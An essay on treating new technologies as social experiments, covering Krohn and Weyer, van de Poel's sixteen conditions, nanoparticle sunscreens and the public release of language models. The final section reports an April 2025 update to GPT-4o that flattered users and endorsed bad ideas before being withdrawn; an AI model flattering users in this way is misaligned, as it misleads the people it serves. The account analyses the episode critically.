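# Society as Laboratory: Real-World Experiments and the Public Release of AI

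## What does it mean to call society a laboratory?

The idea that society serves as a laboratory comes from the sociology of science. It concerns technologies that nobody can fully test before use, because some of their properties appear only when many people use them for years in conditions that no test site reproduces. Whoever introduces such a technology learns from doing so, while the people around it bear the risk. The early cases were nuclear reactors, herbicides and weapons systems, and the public release of AI systems now raises the same issue.

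Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, sociologists at the University of Bielefeld in Germany, developed the idea in two papers. In *Gesellschaft als Labor* (1989), they argued that introducing a new technology often amounts to an "implicit experiment", and that society is becoming an "experimental society", in which researchers produce knowledge while the technology is already in use. In *Society as a laboratory* (1994), they made the case in English, with a definition of experiment and four groups of examples. They use "real-life experiment" to mean a real-world experiment, which is an intervention in society or nature, outside the laboratory, that both applies and produces knowledge. Such an experiment is implicit when the people behind it present it as merely the use of proven knowledge.

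### Science's licence to err

Krohn and Weyer start from scientists' freedom to hold a false theory or run an experiment that fails without anyone treating the failure as a wrong done to others. Scientists won this freedom gradually during the 17th century, at first in the form of royal privileges, and today it counts as a fundamental right. It rests on two conditions. The first is containment, which means that work inside the laboratory has practically no effect outside it, either because researchers can reverse or interrupt an operation or because its effects are negligible. The second is that scientific claims have practically no effect on everyday discussion outside science, so that if scientists reject a theory, or accept it and later drop it, people elsewhere can in principle stop using it too.

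Krohn and Weyer grant that neither condition ever holds exactly. Events in a laboratory are as irreversible as any others, so the most one can ask is that the damage stay small. The condition on discussion fails outright for theories like Darwinism, psychoanalysis and Marxism, which influenced religion, politics and culture. Still, the arrangement works well enough to have shaped modern science. Because errors inside the laboratory do little harm, scientists are freer to make them than people in any other institution, and Krohn and Weyer credit this tolerance with the accelerating growth of knowledge in the modern age. Containment also lets researchers fix the boundary conditions, the surrounding circumstances on which a result depends. A laboratory scientist doesn't revise a theory because the power failed during a run, but a technology used outside the laboratory has to survive power failures,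 and one may force engineers to change their model drastically.

Krohn and Weyer dispute the traditional division between scientists, who produce knowledge, and the rest of society, which is responsible for using it. To use a laboratory result elsewhere, either researchers adapt their science to local conditions or people change their practices to meet laboratory standards. Either way, applying tested knowledge always produces new knowledge that nobody could have gained otherwise. To save money on tests, the United States launched its space shuttle several times before anyone had confirmed that it was reliable enough for manned flight. The astronauts had ejector seats on those launches, but the seats were later removed, and officials used the flights to justify lower reliability standards. When Egypt built the Aswan High Dam, people saw it as at most a complex piece of technology. By 1994,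 according to Krohn and Weyer, it was generally accepted that such dams are experiments with the environment, the climate and even the movements of the earth's crust.

If introducing a technology continues the research, that research takes place without the containment that made its errors excusable. The risk that a theory is wrong passes to society and, as Krohn and Weyer put it in 1989, becomes an irreversible part of society's development. Firms and governments seldom describe their actions this way. They say they are implementing verified knowledge, and they justify it by commercial or other interests unrelated to research.

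### Safety theories and accidents

Engineers develop theories of how a reactor might fail in order to keep it from failing. But testing those theories requires observing accidents, so the more successfully engineers prevent accidents, the less evidence they have about the theories they relied on.

An accident can be part of an experiment even though nobody planned it, because it results from a risk that somebody took. Krohn and Weyer acknowledge that nobody stages accidents to learn from them. But engineers have usually described the accident in advance as having a certain probability, and the operators have run the plant anyway.

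In a 1965 internal memorandum, Clifford Beck, deputy director at the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that anyone who calculates the probability of an accident has to assume certain conditions for its occurrence, and that calculation cannot determine which conditions to assume. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant provided an example ten years later, when someone searching for leaks with a candle started a serious fire. The Reactor Safety Study of the year before had not considered that a major accident could begin with burning cable insulation, or that a candle could set it alight. Engineers later simulated such a fire in their tests of electrical safety systems and found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

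That last detail counts somewhat against the claim that only accidents can test a safety theory. Once the fire had exposed the missing assumption, engineers could check for it with simulations, without waiting for more fires. But a simulation could not have given them the idea of including the candle. Krohn and Weyer's argument is safest as the narrower claim that it may take an accident, or a near miss, to reveal the possibilities that the analysts left out.

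### Three marks and four kinds of case

If every application teaches something, every social change might seem to be an experiment. Krohn and Weyer reject that as too broad. They also refuse to confine the word to laboratories, since this would settle the matter by definition, and they give three marks instead:

- Somebody draws up a theoretical design and formulates hypotheses about future events.
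- Somebody sets up a situation that can test the hypotheses. This includes knowing the relevant boundary conditions, varying some factors under control and arranging to observe the effects.
- There is an organised research process, embedded in a network of scientific institutions.

Krohn and Weyer prefer to speak of hazardous evolutionary change where no organised research takes place. The three marks must be coordinated, but they can come from different actors. For example, a navy might operate a system while a contractor holds the hypotheses and a research institute collects the data. People with no scientific purpose can therefore be part of an experiment. They add that anyone who leaves the laboratory loses some control over the boundary conditions, and possibly all of it, so the demand for a controlled test applies only loosely in the field.

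They sort their cases by what the researchers want to find out. The first group is accidents in complex plants, such as the fire at Browns Ferry, which bear on theories of safety. The second is prototypes, where designers want to learn whether a complicated machine works under real conditions and improve it step by step as they do.

Their example of a prototype is Aegis, a defence system on US Navy ships. Its builders said it could protect ships for hours against simultaneous attack by warships, submarines and hundreds of aircraft and missiles. In the first demonstration of its software, it missed six of 16 targets. When American and Libyan ships fought in March 1986, the Navy discovered that Aegis could not identify the Allied missiles Libya was using, because its programmers had designed it for a confrontation with Soviet weapons.

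Krohn and Weyer go further and attribute several hundred deaths in 1987 and 1988 to malfunctions of Aegis, which is open to dispute. Thirty-seven seamen died when two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in May 1987, but Krohn and Weyer identify the ship's surveillance system as the AN/SLQ-32, and they say in a note only that it has features similar to those of Aegis. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, which did carry Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. Official investigators concluded that the system had worked properly and blamed human error. The ship's data tapes partly support this conclusion, since the system had tracked a climbing aircraft while the combat information centre reported a descending one. Krohn and Weyer answer that a badly constructed interface between crew and machine is also a human error,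 made by the designers, and they point to a partial breakdown of Aegis some days earlier. On either account, the designers lacked reliable data on how crews and machines behave together in combat, which is Krohn and Weyer's more general point.

Cumulative effects arise when small amounts of a substance act over a long time. They depend on how the substance interacts with complex surroundings, so researchers can only partly study them in a laboratory and often do not know what to look for or for how long. The main example is dioxin, an unwanted by-product in certain herbicides and wood preservatives. In 1949 workers at Monsanto in West Virginia and at the German firm Boehringer in Hamburg developed a skin disorder, chloracne. A Hamburg scientist identified the poison, which harmed a rabbit's ear in a solution of only 0.001 per cent. Boehringer changed its process to produce much less of the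 by-product, and in 1957 it wrote to inform the other manufacturers worldwide. At the American firm Dow the letter was "filed and forgotten". Manufacturers kept expanding production with the uncorrected process. Customers first reported chloracne in 1962, and during the Vietnam War American experts found that the herbicides in Agent Orange caused birth defects.

A trial brief in a later lawsuit stated that Dow had done no research on the long-term effects of exposure. Krohn and Weyer reply that the exposure was the research. That seems right only up to 1957, while the industry was learning from the workers' illness. After Boehringer's letter there was still much to learn, about birth defects for instance, but Dow had the basic danger on file, and people fell ill from the old process because Dow had ignored a warning. Calling their exposure an experiment obscures Dow's negligence by implying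 that it did not yet know of the danger.

The fourth group concerns recursive systems, in which effects feed back on their own causes. Even if such a system follows strict laws, nobody can predict how it will develop, and researchers who study it expect surprises. Krohn and Weyer include the destruction of the ozone layer in this group. The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, which began in 1987, brought together 150 groups of scientists from around the world, and their work transformed the understanding of how ozone interacts with other gases. The scientists had hypotheses, observations and organised research, but they were studying damage that others were already doing, and nobody had caused that damage to test a hypothesis.

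### Hypotheses that nobody stated

Brian Wynne, another sociologist of science, had tried to distinguish scientific from social experiments in *Unruly technology* (1988). He argued that a new technology tests assumptions that experts make without stating or recognising them. Because nobody has put these assumptions forward as hypotheses, society cannot get feedback on them or learn from the supposed experiment.

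Krohn and Weyer answer in a note that distinguishes assumptions hidden even from the experts, which are Wynne's concern, from assumptions unknown to the public that come to light only through accidents. They say that in most of their cases there is a well-defined research design and the experts deliberately learn from implementation.

The clearest support for this reply comes from American radiation experiments that a congressional subcommittee described in a 1986 report. Between 1963 and 1965, researchers at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho studied how radioactive iodine travels from air to plants to cows to milk. They exposed people on a contaminated pasture or gave them milk from cows that had grazed there. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they often changed the design between tests to measure different effects.

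Browns Ferry, on the other hand, supports Wynne, since no expert held a hypothesis about candles, publicly or privately. Yet even here the conclusion that nobody can learn goes too far, because the fire revealed the assumption and engineers then tested for it. Wynne is right in a more limited sense, because when experts are unaware of an assumption, learning begins only after the harm, and only if somebody investigates.

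### Is the word stretched too far?

Another worry is that "experiment" is applied so widely that it no longer explains anything. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, does not discuss Krohn and Weyer, but distinguishes the scientific sense of the word from the everyday one. In the scientific sense, an experimenter intervenes in an object of study, aiming at an outcome that is at least partly predictable, while someone who only notes what happens is observing. In everyday speech, people call almost anything an experiment, including a new recipe. In 1993 the Israeli transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and in 1995 to 110. The director of the Road Safety Authority called this an "experiment", though it had no study design, no protocol and no rule for stopping early. Physicians demanded the ethical review required for medical experiments, without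 success, and more people died on the roads.

The Israeli measure should also fail Krohn and Weyer's criteria, since nobody had designed a study. But they allow different actors to meet different criteria, which makes such cases hard to exclude, because researchers who count the deaths afterwards might seem to provide the missing observation. Krohn and Weyer include the ozone hole for roughly this reason, along with a forest fire that a thunderstorm started in 1987 on the border of California and Oregon. Meteorologists used the fire to check the hypothesis that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the earth. Krohn and Weyer admit that the fire may be a doubtful case, but say that in principle they see no strict line between experiments on natural systems and natural disturbances of them. On Hansson's definition the fire was an occasion for observation. This description is better for the purpose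 at hand, because Krohn and Weyer wanted to show that somebody is responsible for the risks of research outside the laboratory, and nobody is responsible for a thunderstorm.

One could respond by tightening the criteria. Karvonen and van Heur, in *Urban laboratories*, ask whether the fashionable term "urban laboratory" is simply a metaphor for urban development, and propose to judge practices that claim the label by their situatedness, change-orientation and contingency. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that tightening would help. In the natural and social sciences, Kroes argues, the experimenter stands outside the system under study, chooses what kind of system to examine, sets the conditions, and decides when to start and stop. Only the outcome is beyond her control, and she would have no reason to run the experiment if she controlled that too.

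An electricity supply includes laws, billing and human operators as well as cables and power stations. Operators may go on strike or depart from a protocol they think is wrong in the circumstances, and parties inside the system try to redesign parts of it to suit their own idea of its purpose. Nobody controls it from outside. If designers alter the technology during the trial, it also becomes unclear which system they have learned about. Kroes concludes that introducing such a technology is not an experiment in the accepted scientific sense, and urges caution in applying rules such as informed consent to it.

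Kroes is responding to the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who had described engineering as social experimentation, but the argument applies to Krohn and Weyer as well. It is partly about the word "experiment". Krohn and Weyer had already conceded the loss of control, and a later paper, *Society as experiment*, openly defends a notion of experiment that is not modelled on the laboratory. Kroes's more substantive objection concerns whether the experiment can be stopped. Calling a new technology an experiment appeals partly because it suggests that we can end it if it turns out badly. Kroes points out that ending it may not undo the social changes it has caused, and that unexpected behaviour may make ending it impossible. Krohn and Weyer never promised that the experiment could be stopped or undone, since on their account the risks of error become irreversible once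 they have passed to society, and their claim about who bears the risk does not depend on anyone being in control.

### Who answers for the risk

In their English paper, Krohn and Weyer say that testing knowledge in places such as working power plants requires a redistribution of responsibility, but they decline to discuss which institutional or legal changes would bring it about. Their German paper includes case studies on legal problems, decision dilemmas and the conditions of negotiation.

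Krohn and Weyer rule out some easy answers. Banning plainly unlawful research, like the radiation experiments, would not resolve the dilemma, because whole branches of science cannot proceed without acting on society. Scientists also cannot keep blaming human failure, unforeseeable disturbances or unknown side effects when a technology goes wrong. Outside the laboratory, these are part of what they study, and a discipline that leaves them out of its models has a weakness to correct. Krohn and Weyer expect society to negotiate more and more often over the conditions for experiments in and on it. They do not say who should take part, or what terms the people exposed to the risk could reasonably demand.

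## When is it acceptable to experiment on society?

A society can learn a great deal from a real-world experiment and still wrong the people who bear its risks. Krohn and Weyer expected more and more negotiation over such experiments but did not specify the terms. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, has proposed some terms. His fullest account, *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), adapts the rules for medical experiments on human beings to the introduction of new technologies.

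### Technologies without a track record

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience of storing nuclear waste, which must be kept safely for up to 10,000 years.

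Unlike Krohn and Weyer's three marks, this definition doesn't depend on whether anybody holds a hypothesis or collects data. Van de Poel calls real-world experiments "social experiments," and a firm can run one without meaning to and without learning anything from it. He wants firms and governments to turn these de facto experiments into deliberate and responsible ones.

Such technologies face the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that they can hardly change it. Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to predict problems better so that designers can remove them early. Van de Poel approves of this but thinks it has limits, because people can't foresee everything and trying to do so can draw attention to thrilling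 but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario in which tiny self-replicating robots consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later conceded that it was improbable and that other worries about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

Van de Poel proposes instead to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and use the results to improve both the technology and the way it enters society. The idea has several sources. Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal social engineering" to revolutionary change, because people can learn from their mistakes when reforms are tried out in a limited part of society. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that planners can't process enough information to plan comprehensively and do best to "muddle through" in small steps. Collingridge traced a number of costly technical failures to a lack of flexibility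 and trial-and-error learning. Aaron Wildavsky added that attempts to prevent every foreseeable risk often weaken a society's resilience, its ability to cope with risks nobody foresaw.

Trial and error works only if the first errors are survivable and are discovered soon enough to act on. Nobody could learn this way from grey goo, however improbable it is, and the harm from slow poisons like dioxin becomes apparent late. So prediction is still needed, and van de Poel's conditions allow for it, since they include laboratory tests before release and the containment of risks.

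### Consent and its limits

Martin and Schinzinger, the engineering ethicists whose view Kroes disputed, had proposed informed consent as a simpler test. They knew that engineers often can't identify everyone a technology will affect, so for those cases they accepted a substitute. Somebody must widely distribute the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand, and a group that collectively represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure must consent as their proxy.

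Van de Poel has several objections. Finding and asking everyone who might be affected may be impossible. Even if it could be done, each person would hold a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Unlike a patient who refuses a drug, a resident who refuses the risk of a nuclear meltdown decides for the whole region. Consent by proxy doesn't clearly solve this, because Martin and Schinzinger don't say whether the representatives must be unanimous. If they must, each representative holds a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the outcome is still consent. Finally, the information a rational person would need may not exist, since nobody yet knows what the technology does.

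The last objection is weaker than the others, because a person can agree to run an unknown risk as long as someone tells her it is unknown. The veto is the serious problem, and it leads van de Poel to ask what else might satisfy the principle that justifies informed consent, which is respect for people's autonomy.

### The sixteen conditions

He starts from four principles that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. To see how these work in practice, he examines the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on human beings, the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration, and the criteria for approving research in the 2009 version of the Common Rule, which governs research on human subjects in the United States. He labels each article with the principle or principles behind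 it. Almost all of them fit the four principles. The exceptions are explanatory passages and two articles about who carries a duty, which he labels "responsibility".

This is only mild support for the four principles, because van de Poel did the labelling himself and defined the labels broadly. The exercise was more useful as preparation for his next step, in which he grouped similar obligations and asked whether each still made sense outside medicine. Some, such as the duty to monitor, carried over almost unchanged, but he had to weaken or replace others. All three codes require a favourable balance of risks and benefits, but nobody can calculate that balance for a technology whose effects are unknown, so he asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit.

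Seven of the resulting conditions concern avoiding harm. Whoever introduces an experimental technology should:

1. first exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about its risks and benefits, such as laboratory and field tests;
2. monitor the risks and collect data, while protecting privacy;
3. be able and willing to change the experiment or stop it;
4. contain the risks as far as is reasonable;
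5. scale up deliberately, so as to avoid large-scale harm and learn more;
6. keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in, the state in which a technology has become too costly to replace or abandon;
7. avoid experiments that undermine resilience.

Two concern doing good:

8. have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits;
9. settle who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment.

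Whether an experiment on society is acceptable depends partly on how responsibilities are divided, because such an experiment has no single trained experimenter. Firms, engineers, regulators and users all take part, and society may learn nothing if each leaves the learning to the others.

Four conditions take the place of informed consent:

10. inform the people exposed;
11. obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies;
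12. give the people exposed influence over the experiment, from its design to the decision to stop it;
13. let them withdraw.

The last three concern justice:

14. keep vulnerable people out of the experiment, give them extra protection, or make sure that they particularly benefit;
15. distribute the hazards and benefits fairly;
16. make sure that any harm is reversible or, where it isn't, compensate for it.

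Democratic approval removes the individual veto but lets a majority impose sacrifices on a minority. Van de Poel relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to prevent this. Withdrawal is the hardest to guarantee. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, argues that researchers who test technologies in everyday surroundings often can't uphold consent or a right to withdraw without severely altering their work. In one of Mollen's examples, street lighting in nightlife areas is designed to alter people's mood, and they can escape it only by leaving the street. Robaey and Simons (2015), in *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, compared existing policies for new technologies with six values behind responsible experimentation and found justice especially lacking.

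Van de Poel also left out some medical rules. The Helsinki Declaration requires researchers to register studies in a public database and publish the results, and none of the sixteen conditions replaces these duties. A firm could monitor its product carefully, tell users about the risks and still keep most of the data to itself, even though the framework is meant to help society learn.

The conditions are prima facie duties, binding unless weightier moral reasons override them. Van de Poel expects people to revise them with experience and warns against using them as a checklist. John Danaher, in *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), wondered whether any of the conditions are essential and whether some may give way to social progress. He also doubted that the framework would catch on in digital technology, where market forces have mostly determined what is acceptable.

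Some conditions for an acceptable experiment depend on others. Nobody learns from expanding an experiment in steps unless someone monitors the results, and people can't withdraw from an experiment they don't know about. Monitoring and informing are therefore harder to give up than the other conditions.

### Growing in steps

Scaling up deliberately matters because a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a product harms a share p of its users, each independently of the others. The chance that a trial with n users shows no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the firm needs this probability to fall to 0.05, which for small p takes about 3/p users, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, that means about 30,000 users. A trial with 1,000 users would show no case about nine times out of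 ten.

If the firm goes straight from its small trial to ten million customers, it will harm about 1,000 of them, unless somebody notices the pattern and stops the sales. If it pauses at 30,000, it should expect to harm about three.

Even if a trial harms no one, a wider release could still harm many people. If 30,000 people use the product and none is harmed, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harm is below about one in 10,000, which could still mean 1,000 cases among ten million customers. This is a reason to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, rather than all at once. If no one is harmed in a stage with n users, the rate is probably below 3/n, so the next stage, with 10n users, should harm no more than about 30 people.

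The arithmetic holds only if somebody recognises a case when it occurs. People might notice an unusual rash at once, but without a comparison group they would miss a single extra heart attack among 30,000 people. A harm that takes twenty years to develop won't appear in a stage that lasts six months. Some harms have no fixed share p, because they arise only once most people use the technology. Scaling up in steps is also of little use to a firm that can no longer change course, so it makes sense that Asveld and Stemerding, in *Social learning in the bioeconomy*, recommend adaptability as well.

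### Sunscreens with nanoparticles

Manufacturers add titanium dioxide to sunscreen because it blocks ultraviolet light. As nanoparticles, it also leaves the cream transparent (European Commission, *Sunscreens with titanium dioxide as nanoparticles*, 2020). These sunscreens had been on sale for over a decade when Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer judged them as a social experiment in *Sunscreens with Titanium Dioxide (TiO2) Nano-Particles* (2010). They used four conditions from van de Poel's earlier work: the knowledge can't be gained any other way, the experiment is controllable, the subjects give informed consent, and the hazards are proportionate to the benefits. Their findings are also relevant to several of the sixteen later conditions.

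The manufacturers had not done all the laboratory testing they could. Jacobs and his co-authors examined more than 150 toxicological studies and found that only a few dealt with swallowing the particles or with short-term effects on the environment, both of which researchers could have tested before anyone sold the product. Many studies had also tested the wrong material, a powder called P25 that its maker sells as a catalyst. P25 is uncoated and has a crystal structure that reacts strongly to light, whereas almost all sunscreens contain coated particles of a less reactive type.

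There was almost no monitoring. Neither Europe nor the United States had a system for reporting adverse effects, and the available instruments could hardly distinguish manufactured particles from natural ones. No one contained the particles, which wash off when people swim or bathe and which sewage plants are poorly equipped to remove. Most manufacturers didn't label their products, mainly because they expected customers to react badly. A worried customer couldn't in practice withdraw from the experiment, because she could stop using one sunscreen but had no way of knowing which others were free of nanoparticles.

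The sunscreens had at least one unexpected effect. A few years after they went on sale, the BlueScope Steel Company investigated defects in prepainted steel roofs and traced them to titanium dioxide in the sunscreen that workers had worn while installing them. No toxicologist would have thought to test for that. The effect was discovered because a steel company needed to explain the damage to the roofs, whereas damage to a lake or a lung might not have been investigated.

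Jacobs and colleagues concluded that selling these sunscreens was a morally unacceptable experiment and that nobody was learning from it. They proposed labels and better detection methods, and suggested that manufacturers add tracers or embed the particles in larger grains that sewage plants could catch. Their criticism of the missing tests and labels is convincing, but they reached their overall verdict too quickly. Sunscreen protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and the older chemical filters can cause allergic reactions. If the conditions are duties that weightier reasons can override, anyone judging the experiment has to weigh these benefits against the failures to meet them before calling it unacceptable.

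Later evidence about the skin has been fairly reassuring. According to *Phototoxic or Photoprotective?*, a review of titanium dioxide in skin products, the European Union's scientific committee on consumer safety has judged the nanoparticles safe in cosmetics for healthy or sunburnt skin. Pelclova, Navratil and colleagues (2019) found in *NanoTiO2 Sunscreen Does Not Prevent Systemic Oxidative Stress Caused by UV Radiation* that people absorb a small amount. Researchers had not agreed in 2010 on whether they did.

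### Does it matter whether we call it an experiment?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, argued in *New Technologies Should not be Treated as Social Experiments* (2013) that the social-experiment approach diverts attention from the traditional question of whether a technology is morally acceptable. In his view, whether anyone calls the technology an experiment is irrelevant to that question. One of his examples was President Truman and the atomic bomb. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), he criticised three possible motives for the approach.

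Van de Poel had replied in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013) that some considerations clearly matter even though they fall outside the traditional question. In the case of the bomb, one of them is whether there were other ways to stop the war. This example doesn't help him much, because any ordinary moral judgement of an action considers the alternatives, and one can ask whether the war could have ended differently without thinking of Hiroshima as an experiment.

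The sunscreens are a better example of his point. If the nanoparticles are as safe as the European committee believes, the technology is acceptable, but the manufacturers still acted badly, because for years they exposed customers to a risk that they had not properly investigated and did not disclose. The customers were lucky, and an assessment of the product alone would not show that the manufacturers had done anything wrong.

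Peterson could answer that it is also a traditional moral question whether a firm may sell a product this way while knowing so little about it. I think we have to concede that, and also that the word "experiment" has no moral force of its own.

Van de Poel's reply holds up only on timing. According to 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, his research project treats the introduction of a technology as a continuing process, not the one-off decision that supporters and opponents both mistake it for. When a technology has no track record, any judgment made before its release is partly a guess, and the duties to monitor it, inform people and stop it if necessary continue after that judgment.

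Van de Poel's position is also stronger if the duties don't depend on whether something is labelled an experiment. Hansson has asked why research should face stricter ethical demands than similar activities outside it. A scientist who interviews people needs approval from an ethics board, while a journalist doesn't. Mollen adds that such differences allow organisations to evade the rules. Kroes, in a chapter of *New Perspectives on Technology in Society* (2017), counts an intervention as an experiment only if somebody intends to learn from it. On that definition, a sunscreen manufacturer that collected no data was not experimenting, and if duties depended on the label, it would owe its customers less than a careful competitor that kept records. Van de Poel avoids this result as long as he bases the duties on people's exposure to poorly understood risks.

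He later broadened his account of what a society can learn from such experiments. *Society as a laboratory to experiment with new technologies* (2017) names three challenges: judging a technology's benefits and hazards, adapting institutions and regulations to it, and handling the new moral questions it raises. Gradual introduction can teach people about all three. They may find that a regulator lacks the powers it needs, or that a familiar moral rule gives no clear answer in a new situation. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, had already described moral principles as hypotheses for people to test in new situations. Medical ethics has also changed in this way. The Nuremberg Code contains no specific duties of justice, but the current Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule include them.

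This gives van de Poel a further answer to Peterson, since nobody can settle in advance whether a technology is acceptable if the standards for judging it may improve along the way. But standards can also change because people have got used to a technology or can no longer do without it. A society that has stopped objecting may have learned that its objections were mistaken, or it may be locked in. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether people would still accept the technology if they could easily give it up.

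## Is the public release of language models a responsible experiment?

When the American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, it called the launch a "research preview". ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. OpenAI (2022) said it wanted feedback from users to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, including problems the company didn't yet know about. ChatGPT was free during the preview, users could report bad answers in the interface, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for feedback.

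Krohn and Weyer expected firms to present their experiments as the use of proven knowledge, but OpenAI did nearly the opposite. It had an organised way of collecting observations, and it said that experience with its earlier models GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. However, it had not stated a hypothesis. The announcement lists known defects, such as plausible but false answers, without predicting what the public would do with the system or naming a result that would end the trial. The launch was closer to an organised search for problems than to a test by Krohn and Weyer's three marks. It was clearly experimental on van de Poel's definition, since people had very little experience of living with a capable, general-purpose chatbot, so his conditions apply regardless of what OpenAI called the launch.

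### The same word for opposite demands

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems to the public and using the experience to correct them. In 2022 the company mainly promised to apply the lessons of each release to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends the approach more fully, adding that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people have the benefits of AI.

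That defence assumes that AI develops gradually. If one system will instead transform the world suddenly, developers can learn little from weaker systems and should treat every model with great caution. OpenAI says it reasoned this way about GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now expects capabilities to grow step by step, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that the view also suits the company's commercial strategy. The view may still be true, but that commercial interest is a good reason for someone other than OpenAI to check it.

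In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories, who included prominent AI researchers, argued that AI laboratories were in an uncoordinated race to build and release systems with potentially disastrous effects on society that nobody could know or control. They asked the laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to work on understanding the systems, safety protocols and governance, but the laboratories did not pause.

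Both sides accept that nobody can predict the consequences, but they disagree about whether the first serious mistake will be small enough to learn from. OpenAI concedes part of the signatories' case, since it says that lessons from one model are not definitive for later models trained differently. It also says some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might then keep them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users or release only tools the AI has developed. These measures would bring back containment, and OpenAI would decide when to use them.

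Misuse and everyday errors are hard to predict in a laboratory, and a pause alone would not reveal them, so OpenAI has the better argument on those risks. The signatories are more convincing about pace. Gradual release gives society time to adapt only if companies hold back each new model until people have learned something from the last one, and competition gives companies a strong reason not to wait.

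### What laboratory tests miss

*LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) makes the most detailed case for studying language models in real use. Developers usually assess a model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Benchmarks cover only the abilities somebody thought to test, and the results may not hold once the model is used in a school or an office. A benchmark for something like fairness may also measure it badly because its designers had no clear idea of what fairness is. Some effects, such as job losses, are not properties of the model, so no test of the model can measure them.

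Forecasts have a different weakness, because they depend on guesses about how people and institutions will respond. Mollen shares van de Poel's worry about far-fetched scenarios and suggests that superintelligent machines may be one. That suggestion was contestable at the time and is harder to defend now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

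Mollen argues that both methods work less well for language models than for most technologies. The models are opaque, partly because of their size. The first GPT model, in 2018, had about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Larger models have also shown abilities that smaller versions lacked. Some researchers attribute these apparent jumps to how others measured performance, but even if they are right, developers can't list everything a new model can do.

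Trials in real settings can fill some of these gaps. New York City's public schools tested whether language models could help teachers plan lessons, and the US Department of Defense compared five models on tasks such as finding internal information. But the findings of such trials can go out of date quickly. Mollen cites an experiment in which Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 Harvard students in 2023. Emails written by people fooled far more students than those written by a model, but that result is not reliable evidence about later models. Kroes's worry about designers who alter a technology during the trial applies especially strongly to language models, because iterative deployment consists of altering them.

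Mollen also finds ethical problems under each of the four principles that van de Poel used. Researchers can't compensate people for harm if they can't identify who was affected by a trial. Private companies increasingly decide what to study, and may keep the results. Consent and withdrawal are hard to secure, for instance when a trial is run at work or in a government office. Firms may be tempted to test where regulation is weak, which would put the most risk on the people with the least protection.

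These arguments concern deliberate research, and Mollen sets aside in a footnote the broader idea that a new technology is itself a social experiment. So the paper doesn't show that releasing ChatGPT was an experiment, and its case for real-world research doesn't straightforwardly justify the release. Following van de Poel, it lists the small scale of trials as an advantage, because this limits the harm from mistakes and makes them easier to correct. A public launch lacks that advantage. The ethical problems mostly come from exposing people who are hard to identify or consult, and a launch exposes many more of them.

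### Two surprises

In *Realexperimente* (2005), Krohn and two co-authors, Matthias Groß and Holger Hoffmann-Riem, describe learning from a real-world experiment as a cycle. Somebody observes a result that differs from what a particular group expected, and the parties adjust their knowledge and interests before intervening again. They were not writing about chatbots, but the cycle helps to show who learned from a release and who bore its harms.

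In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after it passed the company's tests. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on its other results, including a small trial in which users liked the new version.

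This is iterative deployment working much as OpenAI says it should. A surprising problem was noticed quickly, and the company that had caused it made an adjustment. But OpenAI did not need the whole public to discover the problem, because its own testers had given a warning. A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped either, because people tend to like flattery, and a trial that measures how much users like a model will favour a flattering one.

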